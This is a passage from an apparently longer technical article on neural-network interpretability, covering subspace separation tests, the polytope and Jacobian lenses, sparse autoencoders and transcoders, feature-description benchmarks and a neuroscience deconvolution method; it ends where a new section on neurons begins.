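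Suppose two units respond to a verb in the past tense (T = 1, otherwise 0) and a plural subject (N = 1, otherwise 0), and that both can take negative values:

u₁ = 4T + 3N  and  u₂ = −3T + 4N

Both units are mixed. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees gives two new coordinates:

v₁ = 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ = 5T  and  v₂ = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 5N

| Past tense | Plural | u₁ | u₂ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
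| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Ablating u₁ corrupts the signals for both tense and number, whereas ablating v₁ removes only the tense signal. For a past-tense verb with a plural subject, the units' activations are 7 and 1. Setting u₁ to zero leaves v₁ at −0.6 and v₂ at 0.8. Setting v₁ to zero instead leaves the units at 3 and 4, exactly their activations for a plural subject without the past tense.

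A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it can separate the variables only if their directions are at right angles. If u₁ = 5T + 3N and u₂ = 4N, the directions for T and N are (5, 0) and (3, 4), which are 53 degrees apart, so no rotation puts them on separate axes. A general linear map can do this, because u₁ − 0.75u₂ equals 5T and 1.25u₂ equals 5N.

Such a map stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. For two equally strong variables whose directions are an angle θ apart, the condition number is cot(θ/2), which is 2 at 53 degrees and 23 at 5 degrees. A map with a high condition number magnifies small differences in activity, including noise.

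### Three nested levels of separation

Saha and colleagues built a test on these ideas, starting from the double dissociation, neuroscience's standard evidence that two functions are separate. In a double dissociation, damage to one part of the system impairs the first function but spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. Earlier researchers examined the human language network voxel by voxel (a voxel is a small cube of brain tissue in a scan) and found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning, but the two might still separate at another level of description.

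For a layer's activations h, the test looks for a matrix Q that sorts them into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block is for function A, the second for function B, and the third holds everything else. Saha and colleagues define three levels by what Q may do:

- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can also rotate the space.
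- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible map with a limited condition number.

Each level includes the one before it, so the strictest level that works indicates how the network arranges the two functions.

For networks that perform explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts. One has to produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other the answers to task B from z_B. They then run the network on new trials, and at every time step they transform its activity, set one block to zero and transform it back. Their index of double dissociation is

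DDI = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B))

Here s_A is the loss of accuracy on task A when z_A is set to zero, and c_A is the loss on task B from the same ablation. Similarly, s_B is the loss on task B when z_B is set to zero, and c_B is the loss on task A. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss (s_A or s_B) exceeds the larger unintended loss (c_A or c_B).

### Recurrent networks trained on eleven tasks

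Saha and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. Some networks used tanh, which squeezes each unit's summed input into the range from −1 to 1. Others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never goes negative. They mainly compared two tasks with no computation in common: Anti, which requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1, which requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

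In the softplus networks, 74 percent of the units had more than three times as much variance in one of these tasks as in the other, compared with only 30 percent in the tanh networks. An earlier study had concluded from this kind of result that tanh networks have no modular structure.

| What Q may do | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Group whole units, ranked by their variance in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
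| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. So the tanh networks keep the two tasks fairly separate, but along directions that don't line up with the units.

An index of 0.47 is also a stronger result than it looks. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would still be correct a fifth of the time. Even if each ablation reduced its own task to random responses and left the other task unaffected, the index would be only about 0.75 to 0.8.

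The comparison between levels slightly favors more flexible maps, because the search for a linear map starts from the rotation already found. During training, Saha and colleagues also keep whichever version produces the largest selective losses. Even so, in the softplus networks the linear map did a little worse than the rotation on new trials.

The method did not separate DM1 from two other tasks, a version with a delay between the stimuli and a version with an added cue about which stimuli to attend to. Even at the most favourable setting of the linear map, the index was about 0.05 in the softplus networks and practically zero in the tanh networks. These tasks share their core computation, so the failure to separate them is reassuring about the method. But it also suggests that the method may not help with many late units in language models. The film-review unit mixes negation and an adjective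 because one verdict depends on both, which is more like DM1 and its variants than like DM1 and Anti.

### Readable information that a network may not use

Another experiment shows why the test relies on ablation. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicating which to report. Saha and colleagues could not separate motion from colour by regrouping the units or rotating the space, whatever subspace size they tried, but a general linear map did separate them. The table gives the average accuracy on each kind of trial.

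| Subspace removed | Motion trials (%) | Colour trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 |
| Motion | 51 | 84 |
| Colour | 85 | 56 |
| Everything else | 72 | 72 |

These averages give an index of about 0.28. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the highest index one could expect is about 0.37.

Saha and colleagues also tried an older method, which uses regression to find the single axis that best predicts each variable. The axes for motion and colour accounted for 77 and 76 percent of the variance in those variables and were almost at right angles to each other. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percent. The same was true of the context axis, which predicted the context signal almost perfectly, even though the task requires information about the context.

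Suppose, for example, that one unit's activation is x and another's is x plus noise. The best linear predictor of x uses only the first unit. If the next layer takes input only from the second, removing the predictor's direction from the activity has no effect on that layer. A decoder therefore shows that a variable can be read from the activity, but only an intervention can show whether the network depends on the direction the decoder found.

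The right angle between the two decoding axes was also misleading, because it suggested two separate processes when no rotation could separate them causally. The effective subspaces each needed more than one dimension, and the index rose until they had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues trained Q on matched pairs because pretrained vision and language models don't come with two labelled tasks. For images, they redrew each photograph in many artistic styles. Training moved different versions of the same scene closer together in the content subspace, and different scenes in the same style closer together in the style subspace.

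For sentences, the meaning subspace was learned from paraphrases, and the grammar subspace was learned from sentences with the same structure but different words, such as "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Soldiers march through mud on their boots when retreating".

They judged the results by retrieval. For each test image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style or content. The style ratio is the share of style matches in the style subspace divided by the share in the content subspace. The content ratio does the same for content matches, with the subspaces swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, they checked whether the nearest neighbour was the right counterpart. A grammar score of 0.85 means that the nearest neighbour was the grammatical match only 15 percent as often in the meaning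 subspace as in the grammar subspace.

| What Q may do | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Grammar score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Any bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most other vision models behaved like Swin-Base, an image model built from transformer layers, but in the ResNets no map separated style well. In GPT-2 XL, grammar and meaning could be separated at every depth, so the result isn't limited to late layers.

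The content subspace also retrieved images by shape when tested on images designed with conflicting shape and texture, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When Saha and colleagues used the subspaces to predict brain scans, the style subspace did better in early visual areas and the content subspace did better in higher ones, roughly as a neuroscientist would expect.

This evidence is weaker than that from the recurrent networks, because nobody removed the content subspace to see whether the model stopped recognising objects. Retrieval also depends on distances, which a general linear map can change. If style accounts for a tiny part of a layer's activity, the map can magnify that part until it dominates the distances, whether or not later layers use it. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests the natural next step.

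The "units" that Q reorders in GPT-2 XL are coordinates of a layer's output vector, averaged over the tokens of a sentence, not activations inside an MLP block. The BERT experiment suggested that features are only weakly tied to such coordinates, so it is unsurprising that reordering them achieves nothing. The result doesn't show how well grammar and meaning would separate among MLP neurons.

### Did the map find the separation or create it?

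A matrix with thousands of adjustable numbers might separate any two things it was trained to separate, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same set of stretches and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, training on random labels for content and style gave retrieval scores close to chance.

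They also tested whether the method would separate the content of an image of a handwritten digit from the digit's category. It correctly failed to do so, because anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit.

These controls make it unlikely that the map itself creates the structure, but they don't show that the resulting separation is the only one or the most natural one. In some vision settings, the condition number reached about 10,000. With two variables, that would correspond to directions roughly a hundredth of a degree apart, which makes "bounded" a questionable description of the map. However, separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers.

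Removing the leftover subspace from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks, so the networks were using information that belonged to neither named function.

The method also requires someone to name the two functions beforehand, which is the same difficulty that limits tuning curves. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this by looking for subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible. The dependence between subspaces z₁, z₂ and so on is

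dependence = H(z₁) + H(z₂) + … − H(h)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the activity is. Rotating the whole space doesn't change H(h), so a rotation that lowers the other terms must lower the dependence. In practice, the method searches for a rotation that brings each data point close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. For example, a red circle will have close neighbours among all the red shapes if a subspace holds only colour, but only among other red circles if the subspace mixes colour with shape.

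The method doesn't require researchers to name the functions in advance, but they still have to work out what each subspace represents. They do this much as they would for a single unit, by examining which inputs change activity within the subspace and what happens when it is removed. Because the method only rotates, it would presumably miss the separation in the motion and colour networks, where no rotation worked.

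### Directions in a nonlinear network

All these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning, and that more activity along it just means more of the same thing. Black and colleagues argue that this can fail in a nonlinear network. Suppose the activity s along some direction feeds two ReLU units in the next layer:

a = ReLU(s)  and  b = ReLU(3s − 6)

Raising s from 1 to 2 changes (a, b) from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which is the same direction with twice the strength. Raising s to 4 gives (4, 6), a different direction. If b contributes to another category, the original direction now leads to a different answer. Black and colleagues saw something like this in an image classifier. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

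"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" suggests describing regions of activation space instead of directions. In a ReLU network, each unit is on or off for a given input. The inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a flat-sided region called a polytope, and within it the rest of the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. A direction has the same effect throughout a polytope but may have a different effect in another polytope.

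The polytope description is exact for ReLU networks, but the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units. Black and colleagues admit that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and they hope to interpret groups of neighbouring polytopes that behave alike.

Similarly, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a linear system can closely match the computation of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only for one input. The linear system generally changes with the input, so an exact account of what a direction does in one text may not hold for another.

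The objection seems less serious in practice than in principle. Black and colleagues concede that scaling often leads to a related category; a cheetah, for example, is still a big cat. Removing the motion subspace at every time step also left the colour task almost intact on new trials, even though the recurrent networks are nonlinear.

Normalisation also protects transformers from the simplest version of the problem, since doubling the whole residual stream barely changes what the next block receives. It doesn't help when one direction grows relative to the rest, as often happens when researchers steer a model by adding a vector to the stream. A label for a direction is therefore most reliable within the tested range of strengths.

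### Where in the network signals come together

Directions can also show at what depth a model combines its signals. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream h would alter the final layer's stream, and averaged the result over token positions and 1,000 texts:

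J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies the residual stream by J and then applies the unembedding to give a score for every token. Averaging is meant to pick out the model's general tendency to say a word, rather than its use of a concept in one text.

In Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found three ranges of layers, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. In the sensory range, roughly the first 38 percent of the depth, the lens shows little that makes sense. In the workspace, from there to about 92 percent, it shows abstract concepts that persist over many tokens and often appear in neither the input nor the output. In the motor range, the last few layers, the lens instead shows the token the model is about to produce. This gives some support, beyond their position, for comparing last-layer units to motor neurons.

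An arithmetic problem shows the combining step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 when given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the final token, the lens ranks 21 first at about 71 percent of the model's depth, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions at those depths confirmed the order.

In another prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions given to Sonnet 4.5.

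The early boundary could be an artefact, because the lens may work badly in early layers. So the researchers ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of the vectors for two countries and gradually varied the weights. In early layers, the activity followed the mixture smoothly. From about 38 percent of the model's depth, it stayed close to the activity for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. Black and colleagues would expect this kind of sudden change in what the model represents.

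To compare these lens directions with single neurons, the researchers fed a vector along each direction to the next MLP block and measured the size of the block's output relative to its output for random directions. In the workspace layers, the block amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. A neuron's output direction therefore seems to have no special effect on the layer that reads it, although the test used each direction in isolation and the block may respond differently when the rest of the residual stream is present.

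The lens can show information that the model isn't using for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model name the wrong language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The lens directions also account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the stream, and each corresponds to a single token, so they leave most of the activity undescribed.

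A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that even where the lens works well, it identifies variables but not the computation that connects them. In the arithmetic example, it shows 21 and then 42, but not how the layers in between doubled the number.

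## Do learned sparse features explain what neurons do not?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations alone. An investigator does not have to name the functions to separate, as is usually necessary when finding a subspace, and the directions do not have to correspond to single tokens, as they do with the Jacobian lens. A unit that looks mixed may contribute to many of these directions, and the directions may be easier to describe than the unit.

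### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder of an SAE turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, write them as

f = σ(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the b terms are learned constants. Each column of W_d is one entry of the dictionary, a direction in the layer's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. For example, one SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 entries for a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions.

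Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ. Every active feature adds to this penalty, so training favours reconstructions that use few of them. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to match. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the K largest feature activations.

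A transcoder, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues used to trace effects on the output, has the same parts but a different task. An SAE trained on the output y of an MLP block reads y and reconstructs it. A transcoder reads the block's input x and has to predict y:

L = ‖y − W_d TopK(W_e x)‖²

TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. Each transcoder feature has input weights and an output direction, like the neurons it replaces.

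*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose MLP blocks are sparse by design, so the researchers know the right dictionary. The transcoder did better on every metric, at two levels of sparsity and with two other ways of enforcing it. An SAE receives a block's output and only has to find some sparse code for it, while a transcoder receives the block's input and has to learn which input patterns produce which outputs. However, the transcoder has the same form as the blocks in this model, an advantage it wouldn't have with ordinary blocks. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that in ordinary language models, transcoder features were generally easier to describe than those of SAEs with the same reconstruction loss.

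### Why sparsity can separate mixed signals

In the earlier example of two mixed units, a past-tense verb gives them activations of 4 and −3, and a plural subject gives them 3 and 4. A dictionary could have one entry for each unit (and another for the negative direction of the second unit), or one entry for each variable. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The table shows the sum of the feature activations.

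| Input | Units | One entry per unit | One entry per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense only | 4, −3 | 7 | 5 |
| Plural only | 3, 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 7, 1 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a fraction q of the inputs with at least one of the two variables have both. The average is 7 + q with one entry per unit and 5 + 5q with one entry per variable, so training favours the variables only if q is below one half.

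Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that a unit's mixed selectivity comes from adding up directions that each represent something and are rarely active together. This assumption is consistent with superposition, but also with features that simply aren't aligned with individual units. If a unit has no short description because the layer's computation is irregular, an SAE will still return a dictionary, but its entries may not mean anything.

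Learned features can also have nonlinear mixed selectivity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give an example from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. They fed the model 255,994 tokens, nearly its whole vocabulary, one at a time, and none activated the feature. When they put "Despite" in front of each token, 39 did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to have a short description (something favourable after "Despite"), but the SAE didn't break this conjunction into parts, and an investigator still had to vary the context to find it.

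### Are features easier to describe than neurons?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features of the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons. A larger Claude model described each one and used the description to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly more accurate for features, on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

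In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in two open models with two tests. In detection, a language model reads a description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. The activating passages came from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids one weakness of using only top examples. Since neurons are active far more often than features, the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. The table gives medians.

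| What the description is for | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained, random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B features, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B features, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B features, dictionary of 262,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

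The gap is large, but part of it may be due to how the explanations were generated. Choi and colleagues got good descriptions for many neurons in the Instruct version of the same Llama model by generating 25 candidate descriptions and separating positive from negative activations, which Paulo and colleagues did not do.

Newer scores are harder to compare because the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used is easier to pass by luck for neurons than for sparse features. A wrong description of a neuron passes about half the time, while a wrong description of a sparse feature will often produce zero activation on all the test sentences, which counts as a failure. On this test, the descriptions from SAEExplainer passed for 68 percent of features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and 78 percent in layer 25. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got about 86 percent for neurons in the Instruct version of that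 model.

The output test doesn't have this problem, because guessing is right a third of the time in both cases. On it, SAEExplainer scored 76 and 77 percent, against 45 to 50 percent for the best descriptions of units inside MLP blocks. But the features SAEExplainer described come from the residual stream, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that features there are easier to describe by their effects.

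Even the best descriptions of features leave much of their activity unexplained. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, scored the labels on Neuronpedia, a public site of SAE feature descriptions, by how well a simulator could use them to predict activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation was 0.433. Training the model to describe its own features raised it to about 0.456, or about 21 percent of the variance. The test is demanding because it measures how far the activity points along the feature's direction, including weak overlaps that the SAE's threshold would remove.

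A description score well above a neuron's is good evidence that an SAE direction is easier to describe, but not that the network uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with partly frozen weights had features almost as easy to describe as those of fully trained ones. In one version, the encoder kept its random weights throughout training, so a random direction determined when each feature was active. Roughly 30 percent of those features still scored above 0.7, a result much like the BERT illusion.

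### Does the difficulty return with depth?

The answer seems to be no for descriptions of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that scores for sparse features in Gemma 2 9B were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that, whereas scores for GPT-2 XL neurons had fallen with depth.

SAEExplainer reports a less reassuring result for outputs. Its explainer is a copy of the instruction-tuned version of the model under study. It receives a feature's direction as an extra vector in its residual stream and describes it in words. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each feature, another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and training rewards the candidates whose texts activate the feature most strongly.

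SAEExplainer corrects some bad labels. GPT-5 had described one Llama feature as responding to verbs ending in "-s", but texts written from that description didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles, and a text written from this description activated the feature about four times as strongly as the strongest recorded passage.

He and colleagues tested the method at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Both the input and the output scores peaked in layer 12 and dipped in layer 20. In layers 29 and 37, the input score was back above 80 percent, but the output score kept falling and reached its lowest value in layer 37, at 90 percent of the model's depth. (A separate check of layer 29, with fewer training features and four random seeds, gave an input score of 77.5 percent.)

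Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite in Gemma-2-2B. They built an agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments, to describe what activates each feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. The first description passes the input test if at least 80 percent of the texts that should activate the feature do so, and at least 80 percent of similar texts that shouldn't activate it don't. The description of the connection passes if a language model judge scores it at least 4 out of 5.

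The output test amplifies the feature in a text that already activates it, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. The score is

score = (increases covered − decreases covered) / (all increases)

where a token is covered if the output description fits it. For example, if three tokens gain 3, 2 and 1, and the description fits the first two but also fits a token that loses 1, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 is a pass.

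The agent can revise its descriptions and experiments for up to ten rounds. The table gives results for 50 features in each layer.

| Layer (of 0 to 25) | Output score before revision | Output score after | Passed all three before (%) | Passed all three after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 10 | 84 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 6 | 74 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 6 | 74 |
| 18 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 4 | 78 |
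| 24 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 14 | 90 |

Layer 24, the second-to-last layer, has the highest pass rate, but it leads layer 0 by only three features. The output scores before revision are better evidence of an advantage near the output. When Liu and colleagues tried the older method of describing the tokens that an intervention promotes, its scores also rose with depth, from 0.11 in layer 0 to 0.46 in layer 24.

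The two studies differ in more than the size of the model.

| | SAEExplainer | Dual-end study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Descriptions per feature | One for both tests | Separate ones for input and output |
| Evidence about outputs | None | Measured changes in logits |
| Output test | Pick the feature's texts out of three sets | Match the description to token changes |
| Revision | While training the explainer | Up to ten rounds for each feature |

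Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Paulo and colleagues also intervened on features of Gemma 2 9B, using a larger dictionary, and described each feature by the tokens it promoted. The effects were easier to describe in later layers, as in the smaller model.

A more likely reason is that SAEExplainer is trained to describe what activates a feature but tested on how the feature affects the model's output. Its reward can even work against the output score, which fell when He and colleagues generated more candidates per feature so that training could select descriptions with stronger activations. Among 215 features whose inputs and outputs Liu and colleagues could both describe well, the input and output meanings differed in 70.7 percent. One feature responds to tourism and promotes names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". Another responds to the word "progress" and,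 for no apparent reason, promotes British forms such as "whilst".

The two results don't really conflict. One shows that descriptions based on inputs predict effects less well near the output, and the other shows that those effects can be described if someone looks at them. It is unclear why the mismatch is worst in layer 37, since Liu and colleagues don't report how often the two meanings differ in each layer. Running both methods on the same features would help clarify this.

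The 90 percent figure also comes from a lenient test. The agent writes its output description from the same kind of token list that the judge uses to score it, can change the conditions of the intervention, and keeps its best round. If a pass required 5 points for the connection instead of 4, the pass rate over all layers would fall from 80 to 16.4 percent. The procedure also uses 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, so describing a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of a small model would take about 12 billion tokens.

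### What the dictionary leaves out or divides up

No SAE reconstructs a layer perfectly. Researchers call the remainder "dark matter" because it may contain features that the dictionary lacks. Omitting it can make the model's predictions much worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Even a perfect description of all 16 million features would leave out whatever accounts for that difference.

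A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to split features. A feature for dogs may become several features for different breeds, which is harmless if each has a clear meaning. *DECODE* (2026) describes a worse case, "incoherent splitting", in which the boundary between two features is arbitrary. Each feature may then get a convincing description, even though the descriptions don't explain why one is active and the other isn't.

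This may be why studies disagree about the best dictionary size. Paulo and colleagues got better descriptions with the larger dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues matched features of vision models to concepts that people had marked in images, then changed one attribute of an image and checked whether the matching features responded (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). By this measure, moderate sizes worked best, and larger dictionaries could be worse. A narrow feature is easier to describe accurately, but a concept that people care about may be split among many narrow features.

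Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the word "short" always adds two directions to the activity, one for "starts with S" and one for "short" itself, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2, while one feature along the combined direction would have an activation of √2, about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a feature for "short" that includes the direction for S, and a feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *A is for Absorption*. The top examples of the general feature would all be words starting with S, so its description would look right, but it would miss certain words for no reason a reader could guess.

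*C²R* (2026) proposes a change to training that reduces both feature splitting and absorption. The change had no significant effect on how well a language model could predict activations from the feature descriptions, so the usual description scores can't be relied on to detect these faults.

The dictionary also depends on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of them. If the features were the natural parts of the layer, one would expect the runs to share many more.

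Defenders of SAEs can accept this and make a weaker claim. Paulo and Belrose themselves suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activity, not as the complete list of features the model uses. On this view, two dictionaries can contain different features and both be accurate. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that other methods are often better once an investigator knows what to look for, but that SAEs are still valuable for finding things nobody thought of. This is an advantage over tuning curves and most subspace methods.

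Researchers have had a similar exchange about using features to steer a model. In the AxBench comparison (2025), simple baselines did better than SAEs. Arad and colleagues replied the same year that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select features with a strong effect on the output. Liu and colleagues tested this reply on 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma-2-2B. Choosing features by their descriptions at both ends improved the results by 23.2 percent over no selection, but the selection rule from Arad and colleagues seems to have done slightly worse than no selection. This doesn't refute Arad and colleagues, because they had used a larger model and a different judge.

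Transcoders partly address the complaint about reconstruction, but they seem to absorb features about as much as SAEs do. The extra network also needs justification, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of plain neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Better training might fix many of these faults. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic doubt in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but doubts the strong hypothesis that such features are the atoms of the network's computation. If that hypothesis were true, a complete list of the features, with their meanings and connections, would explain everything the network does.

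Smith borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer says of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is accurate and helps predict the program's moves, but no line of the program contains that rule. The tendency results from many other rules acting together. A language model could have similar tendencies, and a search through its features would never find them, however large the dictionary.

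A represented property also doesn't have to be a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use it to count forward from one day to another. An SAE can approximate a circle with several features, such as one for each day. Even if each feature were described well, the descriptions would leave out the order of the days, which the model uses.

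These examples don't show how much of a model's computation the strong hypothesis misses. An SAE can't show it either, since it returns a dictionary whether or not the hypothesis is true. Its reconstruction error gives some indication, but part of that error may come from ordinary features that a larger dictionary would include.

### Separating signals within a recorded neuron

Neuroscientists have used sparsity in a similar way on single cells. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025) introduced deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL) in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*. A recording from one cell has no other units to compare it with, but it does extend over time, and DUNL looks for components with different time courses. It models the firing rate, up to a nonlinear function, as

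r(t) = b + Σₖ Σⱼ xₖⱼ · hₖ(t − tⱼ)

Here b is the cell's baseline, tⱼ is the time of event j, hₖ is the shape of component k, and xₖⱼ is the size of component k after event j. Most sizes are zero. DUNL learns the shapes and sizes together, much as an SAE learns its directions and feature activations. Its encoder follows the steps of a standard sparse-coding algorithm, so its weights are the shapes themselves and need no separate interpretation.

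Suppose a cell's response to a reward has an early component with the shape (2, 1, 0) over three time bins and a late component with the shape (0, 1, 2). On one trial the cell fires 4, 4 and 4 spikes above baseline, which is twice the early component plus twice the late one. On another it fires 2, 3 and 4, which is the early component plus twice the late one. An experimenter who measured the late component by counting spikes in the last two bins would get 8 and 7 and conclude that it had changed, when only the early component had.

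Dopamine neurons in the midbrain combine two overlapping signals when they respond to a reward. A quick burst reflects how noticeable the event is, and the signal that follows reflects how much better or worse the reward was than expected. Experimenters used to separate the two signals by choosing time windows by hand. Tolooshams and colleagues recovered both signals from the activity of single neurons on single trials.

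DUNL can't separate signals that always rise and fall together, just as an SAE can't separate features that are always active together. Its task was also easier than an SAE's in a late layer, because researchers already suspected that dopamine neurons carry the two signals. The researchers also controlled the size of the reward, so they could check what each component meant.

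## When can single neurons still carry an explanation?

An SAE or a transcoder only approximates part of a network, so a description of its features can be true of the approximation but false of the network. Neurons are parts of the network itself. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so everything the block computes passes through the individual neurons' activations. Using neurons requires no additional training, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error.

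*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way an imitation can mislead. A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to several later layers at once. In a toy model whose computation the researchers knew, such transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the model's behaviour. If a language model got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, such a shortcut would lead straight from Dallas to Austin, and the explanation would leave out Texas.

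Mixed neurons are still hard to describe in full. But investigators often want to explain just one behaviour of the network, and neurons are much better suited to that.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

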